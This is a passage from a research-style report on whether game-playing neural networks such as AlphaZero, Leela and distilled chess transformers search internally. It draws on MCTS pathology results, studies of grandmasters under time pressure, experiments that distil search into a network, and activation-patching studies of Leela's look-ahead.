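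These results mostly concern minimax, the fixed-depth search of traditional chess programs. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested whether more search can also make MCTS play worse. They generated artificial games with a chosen "critical rate", the probability that a move other than the designated best one turns a win into a loss. For each setting, they ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations on 500 games, with position estimates modelled on Stockfish's. At a critical rate of 1, larger searches made worse decisions whatever the other settings. At 0.9, the effect depended on the number of available moves and on how widely the search explored, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

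MCTS can go wrong even with perfect evaluations, because it averages the results below each move. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of won positions is 100% right after the winning move and 0% right after the losing move. This gap shrinks to 50 percentage points one ply later and halves with every further ply, so a search that spreads its simulations evenly compares two nearly equal averages. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens if the exploration constant is large enough, but for 100 simulations their proof requires a constant of about 330, while values near 1 are common. In their experiments, pathology appeared at much lower values than the proof requires.

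The paper does not show that MCTS is pathological in any real game. It also estimates critical rates in chess, and 40 to 50% of the sampled positions had rates above 0.9, although chess programs plainly benefit from search. Many of the other positions were very forgiving, so errors in chess are not dangerous at every turn, as they are in the artificial games. Still, a program that searches can perform worse with more search, and some reasoning models also get worse with longer thinking.

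### The tested budgets are too close together

A curve can also be flat because the experimenter tested too narrow a range of compute. Suppose a program examines every line in a game with 30 legal moves per position, and only changes its move after completing a full extra ply. If it finishes four plies in one second, it needs about 30 seconds to finish five. It will play the same moves with 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, so a tenfold increase in compute will bring no gain.

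MCTS has no such steps built in, but it can also stay on the wrong move for a long time, as it did for about 175 simulations in the knight example of the previous section. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that, in the worst case, the time MCTS needs to settle on the best move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. For such a problem, a curve could be flat over every practical compute budget.

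A rise can also go undetected if too few games are played. Heinz's estimate that chess matches need at least 1,000 games applies here, and a gain as small as the 2 percentage points in the simulator experiment would be easy to miss.

### What a flat curve still excludes

Measurement error aside, a flat curve is enough to show that the system gains nothing from extra compute on the tasks and over the range tested. That is often all someone needs to know to decide how much compute to pay for.

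A lack of improvement with more compute rules out search only if the tester knows that a searching system would have improved. That requires tasks with room for improvement, a wide range of compute budgets, extra compute that goes into the search, and a model and evaluations accurate enough for a longer search to find better actions.

The results of Hamrick and colleagues give a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. With the learned model, performance did not rise with more compute on five of the seven tasks, although the program was searching in all of them. Suppose a system using only heuristics never improves with more compute, and a tester initially considers search and heuristics equally likely. A flat curve then raises the probability of heuristics from 50% to only 58%. With the real simulator, performance failed to rise on only one task in seven, and the same calculation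 gives 88%. These numbers come from only seven tasks and one algorithm, but the difference between them is large.

Hamrick and colleagues could swap in the real simulator because MuZero keeps its model separate from its search. A tester who suspects that an ordinary neural network searches internally can choose harder problems and test a wider range of compute, but cannot replace the network's internal model with a better one. If such a network's performance doesn't improve with more compute, that could mean either that it doesn't search or that it searches badly.

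## Does strong play at speed show that chess experts recognise moves instead of calculating them?

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much of a chess master's skill is calculation and how much is recognising familiar patterns. They cannot inspect a grandmaster's thinking as a programmer can inspect MuZero's code, so many have studied how well players perform with less time. If masters play almost as well in a hurry, they were presumably not using the extra time to search, just as flat returns to inference-time compute suggest that a model is not using the extra compute to search.

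### The recognition theory

In 1946 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study of how chess players choose their moves. He found that world-class players focused on the promising moves much earlier than weaker experts did, though they did not consider many more moves. He wrote that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. Skilled players could also memorise a position almost perfectly after a brief look. De Groot concluded that trained perception was a key part of chess skill.

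Chase and Simon developed this into the chunking theory in 1973. A chunk is a group of pieces that often occur together. Players store chunks in long-term memory along with typical moves and an evaluation, so seeing a chunk brings a move to mind. The theory allows for search, because a player can imagine the position after that move, recognise chunks there, and repeat the process. AlphaZero's network similarly generates candidate moves throughout the search tree.

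Holding, the main critic of chunking theory, argued in 1985 that chess skill rests on search, general knowledge and evaluation, much as it does in a computer program. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, conceded that chunking theory had underestimated the size of chunks and how much players store in long-term memory. They rejected his other criticisms and said that his theory lacked key mechanisms.

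Gobet built a computer model, SEARCH, that combines recognition with look-ahead. When the model has 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster, 62% of the moves it considers come from templates (larger patterns that grow out of common chunks), 23% from chunks and 15% from general heuristics. Recognition deepens the search by suggesting moves to follow, but also shortens it by supplying evaluations that make further search unnecessary.

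Most of the researchers agreed that masters both recognise moves and calculate them, but disagreed about the proportions. Gary Klein, whose research on experienced decision makers influenced training well beyond chess, went further and wrote that "people with experience rarely engage in the process of choosing among several options". His model includes mentally simulating an option, so in this report's terms he allows for look-ahead but claims that experts rarely search.

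### Kasparov against whole teams

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of recognition processes and look-ahead search*, used matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played a whole national team of four to eight opponents at once. If he divided his time evenly, he had between a quarter and an eighth of the time he would have had for a single game. A strength of the design is that each opponent had only one game to think about, so if having less time weakened Kasparov's play, his results would show it.

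Kasparov's tournament rating was 2750, and he performed at 2646 in these matches, with less time to think. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2750 would score about 65% against one rated 2646. Gobet and Simon described his skill in the matches as "only slightly lower" and concluded that recognition plays a much larger part in high-level chess than looking ahead.

Critics disputed that 104 points was slight. Van Harreveld and colleagues pointed out in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) that the drop would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth at the time of the matches, and to around 60th when they were writing. Chabris and Hearst objected that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet later added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* and gave a median of 2682, with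 the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points. The drop is therefore smaller than the ordinary variation between matches, which makes its true size hard to estimate.

The bigger problem is that nobody had said how many points a player who relied on search would lose with less time. The chess programs discussed earlier give a rough idea. If each extra ply multiplies the compute by 5.5, a program given between a quarter and an eighth of its usual time searches about one ply less deeply. In Heinz's experiment, one ply was worth 169 points to Fritz 6 at the shallowest depth he tested and 84 at the deepest. Kasparov's loss of 104 points falls between them. Fritz was playing copies of itself and Kasparov was playing people, so I would not read much into the exact numbers, but a loss of that size is no reason to think that a player wasn't searching.

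### Fast games between hurried players

In an earlier study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988), three masters and three much weaker players each played blitz games and slower games of 40 moves in 90 minutes, and grandmasters judged the quality of their moves. By these judgments, the weaker players did worse in blitz and the masters did not. But Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, note that the judgments did not distinguish the two groups in the slower games, where the masters' ratings implied that they would win almost every time. Judgments that missed such a large difference could easily have missed the effect of a faster clock.

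In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) used results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. He reasoned that if fast processes such as recognition account for much of the variation in skill, blitz results should closely follow players' overall ratings. They did, with players' blitz ranks accounting for 64% to 81% of the variation in their ranks by ordinary rating.

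Burns's correlation shows that players who are good at slow chess are mostly also good at fast chess, but this would also be true if good players were simply quicker at calculating. Both players are short of time in blitz. As in the matches between Leela and Stockfish at equal time limits, everyone could be playing far worse while the better player still won as often as before, and the correlation would stay high.

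His argument also depends on blitz leaving little or no time for calculation. Chang and Lane (2016) questioned this in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess*, finding that blitz players, especially the stronger ones, spent considerable time on a few moves. Five minutes for 40 moves is 7.5 seconds per move on average, but a player who makes 30 of them in two seconds each has 24 seconds for each of the other ten. The stronger players also blundered less, and their blunders tended to involve deeper calculation.

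### Counting mistakes instead of wins

Measuring the quality of the moves directly avoids the problem that the opponent is hurried too. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games between top grandmasters at six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds per move, with games between the same players at about three minutes per move. A chess program counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones, a statistically significant difference.

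Gobet accepted that the players got worse but thought the result favoured recognition. They had less than a sixth of the time, yet made only 36.5% more blunders, or about two more per 1,000 moves. He argued that the time cut would have hurt their play more if their skill depended mainly on search.

Strong play at speed does not show that experts recognise moves instead of calculating them, because search programs would also lose little from having less time. A sixfold cut in thinking time reduces a program's search depth by about one ply. In the experiment with Crafty, an extra ply changed the program's choice in only 15 to 17% of positions, and many of those changes would have been worth much less than 1.5 pawns.

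A rise in blunders of this size can also lower a player's rating only slightly. Going from 5.02 to 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves is an increase of more than a third, but in games of 45 moves it adds only one blunder every 12 games. If each extra blunder turns a draw into a loss, the player's score falls by about 4 percentage points, or 29 Elo points. If each turns a win into a loss, the drop is about 58 points.

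Gobet also complained that a program set to find blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between strong players. Vidulich and Tsang therefore added up every error their program found, however small. They used the 1998 and 1999 tournaments at Wijk aan Zee, where 20 grandmasters played each other both at about three minutes per move and at 7.5 seconds. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 pawns in the slow games to 0.38 in the fast ones, and it rose for 18 of the 20 players.

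This is good evidence that time matters even to the best players, but weaker evidence that they use it to search, because people make more mistakes in almost any task when they hurry. Chabris and Hearst wrote that extra time lets skilled players recognise more patterns as well as analyse further ahead, and Gobet replied that his own model obviously predicted this. In his model, recognition happens repeatedly, since each position a player imagines is another chance to recognise something.

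### First thoughts and second thoughts

Moxley and colleagues (2012) studied players' thinking more directly by asking them to think aloud while they looked for the best move in a tactical position. Players had five minutes, and a program scored both the first move they mentioned and the move they finally chose. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836.

Both the stronger and the weaker players' final moves were significantly better than the first moves they thought of, especially in difficult positions. Players kept their first move 45% of the time overall. In easy positions, the stronger players kept it 73% of the time and the weaker players 50%. In difficult positions the rates were similar, at 22% for the stronger players and 25% for the weaker ones.

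This is closer to evidence of search in the strict sense than any of the evidence from time limits, since players considered one move and then chose another. It probably understates recognition in one respect, because the players' average rating was well below grandmaster level and grandmasters may have better first ideas. It probably also overstates recognition, because the first move a player mentions need not be an instant reaction. De Groot's players spent about three minutes on average getting their bearings before they proposed any moves, and may have calculated a good deal in that time.

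Experts also seem to search more than de Groot thought. In 2004 Gobet and Campitelli gave players complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper and faster and considered more positions. On these measures, strong masters sometimes scored ten times higher than in previous studies. But when the same players had at most ten seconds to decide, their results fitted the predictions of the recognition theories. De Groot may have found only small differences in search between stronger and weaker players partly because his positions did not require much of it.

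### Players who decide how long to think

A recent analysis seems to point the other way again. The economists Uwe Sunde, Dainis Zegners and Anthony Strittmatter reported in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) that professionals' faster moves are better, and in 2026 they published a larger version of the study. According to Silicon Canals, it covers more than 215,000 moves by players rated at least 2500. In classical, rapid and blitz games, faster moves were more likely to match the first choice of the engine Stockfish, even after the economists controlled for the difficulty of the position and the time left on the clock.

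The headline in Neuroscience News, *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions*, goes beyond the evidence. The players chose how long to think, and they think longest when they can't find a good move, so spending more time on a move is a sign of trouble. Some of that difficulty is specific to the player, so no engine can measure it. The same analysis found that players with a larger overall time budget tended to make better moves.

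The world championship matches studied by Vidulich and Tsang show both patterns. Seven champions, from Botvinnik to Kasparov, had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. They spent over six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20 and less than two on moves 36 to 40, and their errors grew steadily from move 21 to move 40. At move 41 they received more time, slowed down and made far fewer errors. Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slow ones, as Sunde and his colleagues would expect, but they were much worse on moves 36 to 40, when many players had to hurry.

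The players in these matches ran short of time partly because of how they had spent it earlier, perhaps on unusually hard games, so even these matches don't isolate the effect of having less time. The improvement after move 40 is harder to explain this way, because players received extra time at that move whatever the position.

### What a time limit controls

Speeding up the clock doesn't cleanly separate recognition from search. It was meant to prevent search while leaving recognition intact, so that any remaining skill would be recognition. But players can still calculate for a few seconds and think during the opponent's turn, and they have less time to recognise things. Vidulich and Tsang suggest removing the thinking time on the opponent's turn by having people play an engine that replies instantly. Another approach is to limit how long players see the position. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues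 (2023) did this in *Intuition in chess*, asking 63 players, some of them world-class, to evaluate problems after a short look.

Comparisons of blunder rates also need to use the same engine. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, used a stronger engine to reanalyse the Monaco games that Chabris and Hearst had studied, and the measured blunder rate in the fast games rose from 6.85 to 7.21 per 1,000 moves. In later editions of the tournament, the rate was down to 5.84. They think this was mainly because ordinary tournaments had adopted shorter time limits, which gave grandmasters more practice at playing quickly. If so, the effect of hurrying depends partly on what players are used to, and is weaker evidence of how they think.

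Even with all of this controlled, an experimenter would need to know how large a loss each theory predicts. Gobet made this point against Chabris and Hearst, arguing that without quantitative predictions, or the blunder rates of weaker players for comparison, no one can say whether a 36.5% increase is large. The same objection applies to the 104 points that he and Simon had called slight. He proposed borrowing a method from computer science, where researchers vary a program's knowledge and its search independently and measure how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

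## What happens to the returns when search is distilled into a network?

A chess master may recognise a move today because she once had to calculate it. Researchers can make a similar change in a program through distillation, which means training a neural network to give immediately the answers that a search needed thousands of steps to find. Even if the network plays as well as the searching program, only the searching program can use extra compute.

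### From search to reflex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described a training loop of this kind and called it expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, which is slow and strong. The apprentice is a policy network, which picks a move in a single forward pass. Each round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a stock of positions.
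2. The expert searches each position and records the result.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those results from the position alone.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice to decide which moves deserve attention, which makes its search stronger.

The network can then learn more from the stronger expert in the next round. Anthony and his co-authors compare this to the way study improves a person's intuition, which then makes later study more productive.

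"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" reports tests of the method on 9×9 Hex. The first expert was an older kind of MCTS program that used random playouts and 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice network could learn to copy either the one move the search chose or the share of visits that every move received. Both kinds of apprentice failed to predict the search's chosen move about 47% of the time, but the one that learned from visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger. If a search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves, either is probably fine, and an apprentice trained only on the chosen move doesn't get that information.

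After more training, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned from, a result that so few games can't distinguish from an even match. One pass through the network therefore played about as well as 10,000 simulations of that search. Search still added a lot when Anthony and colleagues let the apprentice guide it. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

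### AlphaGo Zero without its search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came just before AlphaZero, learned through much the same loop. DeepMind (2017) described it as its own teacher, because it started from random play and used no human games. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it ran 1,600 simulations before each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds. Its network outputs a preference p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

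(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result of the game, π is a move's share of the search's visits, and the sum runs over all moves. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and c is a constant.

The middle term of the loss trains the network to match the search's visit shares. In the knight puzzle from the earlier sections, the network gave the winning knight sacrifice a preference of 0.1 and the two quiet moves 0.6 and 0.3. A search of 200 simulations finds the checkmate and ends with about 50% of its visits on the knight move, 38% on the first quiet move and 12% on the second. With these shares as targets, the middle term is 1.49, and it falls to its minimum of 0.97 when the preferences equal the shares. After enough training on such positions, the network prefers the knight move without running any simulations. But the network learns whatever the search concludes within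 its budget, including mistakes. If the search had stopped at 100 simulations, when only 2% of its visits had gone to the knight move, training would have lowered the network's preference for that move.

Silver and his team also measured how much of the search the network had absorbed. They trained a larger version for 40 days on 29 million games, then entered both the full program and the raw network in a tournament. The full program had five seconds per move, while the raw network played its preferred move without searching. The full program rated 5,185 and the raw network 3,055.

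Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody can check that figure directly, but the gap is clearly enormous. Even so, the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

This is consistent with the result from Hex, where the apprentice network caught up with a search that didn't use it. The search in AlphaGo Zero uses the network to choose lines and evaluate positions, so the search improves whenever the network does.

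### Chess without a tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without tree search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to produce them.

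They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the right bin from a position and a move. The largest had 270 million parameters. The network rates every legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest expected value.

This player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess. It could not have looked up its answers, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, and only 1.33% of the positions in the test puzzles appeared there.

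The rating needs several qualifications. Against other programs on Lichess, the same player rated only 2299. When its top five moves all seemed more than 99% likely to win, it tended to play on without making progress toward a win, so Ruoss and his co-authors let Stockfish pick among those moves. The network also remained weaker than Stockfish, which had produced its training data. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299, while Stockfish rated 2711 using 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it had used to produce the data.

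"Searchless" is also slightly loose here, because the program rates every candidate move by its predicted outcome and plays the best one, which is a search one move deep. Programs that play a policy network's top-ranked move don't do this search.

A change in training brought the transformer level with AlphaZero on puzzles, though not in tournament play. Ordinary classification treats all wrong bins alike, so when the answer is 63%, it penalises a prediction of 62% as heavily as one of 2%. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, instead spread each target over neighbouring bins. Ruoss and his co-authors report that with this change the 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. AlphaZero was still 171 points stronger in their tournament.

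Later networks needed far less compute. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer designed to fit the geometry of the chessboard and trained on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with 600 nodes per move. When it played its first choice of move, it reached a rating of 2347 and used about a thirtieth of the operations that the 270-million-parameter network needs per move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced its successor, which reached 2374 with one forward pass per move and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best.

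These ratings are anchored to the 270-million-parameter network's rating of 2299, so they are roughly comparable with those from the tournament of Ruoss and his co-authors, where Leela rated 2858 with 400 simulations. The best searchless player is therefore still about 400 points behind Leela using a search that is tiny by the standards of chess engines. Full engines are far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale.

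The label "grandmaster-level", which several papers use for these networks, is doubtful. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that it rests on online blitz ratings and engine tournaments, and that nobody has tested the networks at classical time limits. Besides the online blitz games, they found only five games against a human, a player rated above 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network won all five.

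### A good guide is not quite a good player

Part of the remaining gap may come from the training target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that in the full engine, Leela's policy network suggests which moves the search should explore. The network only needs to rank the best move near the top, because the search can promote it later, whereas a player without search has to get the first choice right.

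Miłosz and his co-authors found that when the 2026 network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time. They then trained the network further through self-play without search, rewarding wins and draws. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its accuracy on forced mates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength hardly changed. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and they warn that picking the best of many versions inflates that figure.

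When a version was trained on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose to 96.8%, the highest in the study, but its rating dropped by 258 points. Puzzles are therefore a poor substitute for games in measuring how much of a search a network has absorbed.

### Why such a network has no returns curve

The distilled network runs a position through a fixed series of layers and outputs a preference for each move. It finishes after one pass even if the clock allows ten minutes, and a second pass gives the same answer. Measuring a returns curve requires a setting that spends more compute on the same position, and the network has none. A flat line between its ratings at one second and at ten minutes would only show that it used the same compute both times.

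An experimenter can also use a larger network, which takes more compute per move, but that is a different system. Monroe and colleagues gained 92 points by evaluating every legal move, which takes about 20 times as much compute as one pass. That is about 21 points per doubling of compute, but the gain comes from a one-move search that they added around the network.

Jones found in Hex that training compute can replace search. Distillation is the extreme case, in which all the compute for search has moved into training.

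### Putting a search back around the network

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek et al., 2024) introduces the multi-action-value model (MAV), a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters that reads a board position as text and writes out the legal moves with their estimated values. For chess, it learned these values from Stockfish, much as Ruoss et al.'s network did. MAV can also write out the position that results from a move, so an MCTS program can use it to both simulate and evaluate future positions.

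MAV's rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, 3131 with 500, and 3209 with 2,000. From 100 to 2,000 simulations, it gained about 51 points per doubling, close to the 58 that Alsakka measured for his small chess network. Schultz and colleagues caution that the ratings are estimates anchored to blitz ratings, although the search would be too slow to play blitz.

The same pattern appears wherever researchers have rated one network with and without search.

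| System | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 (5 seconds per move) | 2,130 | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1777 | 2470 (400 simulations) | 693 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 (400 simulations) | 566 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| MAV (chess) | 2923 | 3209 (2,000 simulations) | 286 | Schultz and colleagues |

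Each row has its own scale and search budget, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence of which network absorbed its search best. Search still improved every one of these networks, but that does not show whether the network itself searches. An outer search would also improve a network that only stored heuristics, as long as its evaluations were reasonably accurate.

### Distilling the procedure instead of the result

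Schultz and his co-authors also trained a version of MAV to carry out a search in writing. They used Stockfish to help build search trees up to three moves deep and five moves wide, and wrote each one out as text. After training on these, the model could write out a tree of a requested depth and breadth, evaluate its branches and name a move, all within one response. In a sample of 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the right shape 99.6% of the time.

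In one example, the model first rated an inferior move highest, then worked through three candidate lines and switched to the only winning move, a capture on g6. Its playing strength also rose as it was allowed to write larger trees.

This version of MAV meets even the strict definition of search, because it writes down several lines of play, evaluates their outcomes and chooses among them. It has a rising returns curve because it learned to reproduce the steps of a search. The original MAV shares its architecture, its teacher and most of its training, but learned to reproduce only the results of a search and has no returns curve.

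### Taking the written reasoning away

Researchers have also done the reverse with language models, training them on written reasoning and then removing it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with models that had learned to write a chain of thought before answering. They deleted the beginning of the written steps, trained the models on the rest, and repeated this, deleting a little more each time, until the models went straight from the question to the answer.

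GPT-2 Small, an early, very small language model, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. Models trained only on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. With the method, the larger Mistral 7B got just over 50% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but it did better when it wrote out its steps.

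Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, trained models on the final answers of several slower procedures, without the intermediate text. Some procedures, such as rephrasing a question before answering it, distilled well, but chain-of-thought reasoning for mathematics did not. How much accuracy a model keeps therefore seems to depend on both the task and whether training removes the steps gradually. A plausible reason is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out.

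The multiplication result helps interpret the chess networks. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, and GPT-2 Small has little more than 100 million parameters, so it cannot have stored the products and must be carrying out some procedure in its layers. So a network that gains nothing from extra time can still compute its answer in steps. But multiplication involves no choice between alternatives, so this is not an example of a compiled search.

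### Stored heuristics or a compiled search?

Distillation may leave a network with a large collection of chess heuristics. In that case, Stockfish or Leela did the searching during training, and the network learned which features of a position tend to go with which conclusions. Alternatively, training may have built a small search, or part of one, into the layers, and the network runs it on every new position.

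Ruoss and his co-authors lean towards the second reading. They argue that the network's success on new positions rules out memorisation and suggests that it has absorbed an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow. A heuristic, such as the rule about knight forks, also works on positions the player has never seen, so both readings remain possible.

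They also varied the number of layers while holding the parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was about 41% with 4 layers, 80% with 8 and 81% with 16, and fell slightly with 32. They note that a transformer may learn to spread an iterative computation, such as a search, across its layers, in which case more layers would allow a deeper search. But complicated heuristics also need several layers, since a network has to recognise pieces and threats before it can recognise a combination of them.

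Evidence for stored heuristics has similar weaknesses. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so familiar patterns should be less useful, while search should work as well as ever if its evaluations stay accurate. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) states that the 270-million-parameter network drops "closer to amateur level" in this variant, but the ratings that Schultz and his co-authors report suggest a much smaller drop. Their version of the network was 145 points stronger than Stockfish at level 10 in ordinary chess and 67 points stronger in Chess960. Stored heuristics would explain the smaller lead over an opponent that searches, but so would a compiled search whose evaluations were less accurate in unfamiliar positions, as MuZero's were for unfamiliar actions.

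Forced checkmates are another test, because their length shows how far ahead a player would need to look. Monroe et al.'s 2026 network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer puzzles give the network more chances to fail, because it has to find every move, but that doesn't fully explain the decline. If the remainder of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three.

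A compiled search with a fixed depth might do well up to that depth and then fail abruptly. The decline here is gradual, which fits heuristics that become less reliable as the mate gets further away. It also fits a search that follows only a few lines and is more likely to miss the right one as the lines get longer.

Some of the networks' judgements are hard to explain as a compressed copy of a long search. In one game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela's side was losing but could set up a fortress, a defensive formation that the opponent cannot break down. In one pass, Monroe and Chalmers' network gave the only drawing move a preference of 92.8% and rated the position as a probable draw. Stockfish still rated it as easily winning after searching 11 billion nodes. The network seems to have recognised a type of position, but the developers chose this single example, and a network that recognises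 fortresses could still look ahead in other positions.

A returns curve cannot show whether any of these networks searches. If someone fixed AlphaZero's budget at 800 simulations per move and removed the setting that changes it, AlphaZero would take the same time over every position and gain nothing from a longer clock, although it would still run a tree search before every move. The network that Guez and his co-authors imagined only imitates a planner. If it imitated AlphaZero well enough, it would play the same moves and have the same flat curve without searching.

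## Can a network look ahead when its computation is fixed?

A returns curve cannot show whether a single-pass network represents future moves or only reacts to patterns, so researchers have to examine what the network computes between input and output. They have done this in most detail for the chess network Leela.

### Inside Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues studied a policy network that its developers had trained to imitate tree searches. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Information about a move tends to be stored in the activations of the squares the move involves, so an experimenter can investigate where on the board the network stores it.

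The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept those where heuristics were unlikely to be enough. They discarded a puzzle if a tiny network of 390,000 parameters gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They also discarded puzzles where the opponent's reply was not fairly obvious, and puzzles that Leela failed, since they would not have known which line to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles. The findings therefore describe Leela only on hard tactical positions that it solves.

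Their main tool was activation patching. For example, in the knight puzzle, White gives up the knight on g6 and then mates with the rook on h4. The experimenters make a corrupted copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move but has little effect on the tiny network's answer. They run Leela on both positions, copy one square's activations at one layer from the corrupted run into the normal run, and let the normal run finish. If Leela now gives the winning move much less probability, the replaced activations held information the network needed.

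In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands, h4 in this puzzle, cut the log odds of the correct move (the logarithm of the odds in its favour) by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

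Jenner and colleagues then looked at how this information reaches the decision. The network passes information between squares through attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carries it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, for example from h4 to g6. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece, such as a rook, could move between. When the third move was a rook move, blocking the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This test used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so the network seems to work out some of what the piece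 will do after it lands.

They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a specific fact from the activations. Given the first move, it predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The patching results are stronger evidence than the probe results, because a probe can pick up information that a network never uses. They still leave room for doubt, because the memorised rule for the knight puzzle also depends on what is happening on h4. A network with thousands of such rules would fail many of the same tests.

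The selection of puzzles matters too. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single connection in layer 12 no longer stood out and cutting all the head's other connections did more damage.

### Longer lines and second choices

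Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for look-ahead to later moves in the same network. He sorted puzzles by the pattern of squares the moves land on, because Leela handles different patterns differently. In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move, though the size of the effect varied a lot. A probe for the seventh move (the player's fourth) did poorly, but better than on a random network. Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

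The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns of squares whether they occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This is more consistent with a reusable procedure than with a separate rule for each situation, although a rule about a pattern of squares could also apply at several points in a line.

Cruz also tested for something closer to search. He found 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves that led to different continuations, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about 50%. Patching the third move of one continuation often raised the odds of the first move of the other. So the network represents more than one line, and later moves in one line affect whether it plays the other.

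This is the best evidence that a single pass of Leela compares alternatives. However, it covers only positions that Cruz selected because the network favored two moves about equally. Two competing patterns could also produce the same result. Cruz says he "cannot definitively determine" whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### The case for patterns

One critic of Jenner and his co-authors argued that all their evidence was consistent with the network recognising multi-move patterns. Such a pattern requires that certain pieces can reach certain squares later, so a network that recognises it has to represent those squares. In the critic's view, an algorithm generalises to unusual positions, whereas patterns must be learned in many versions.

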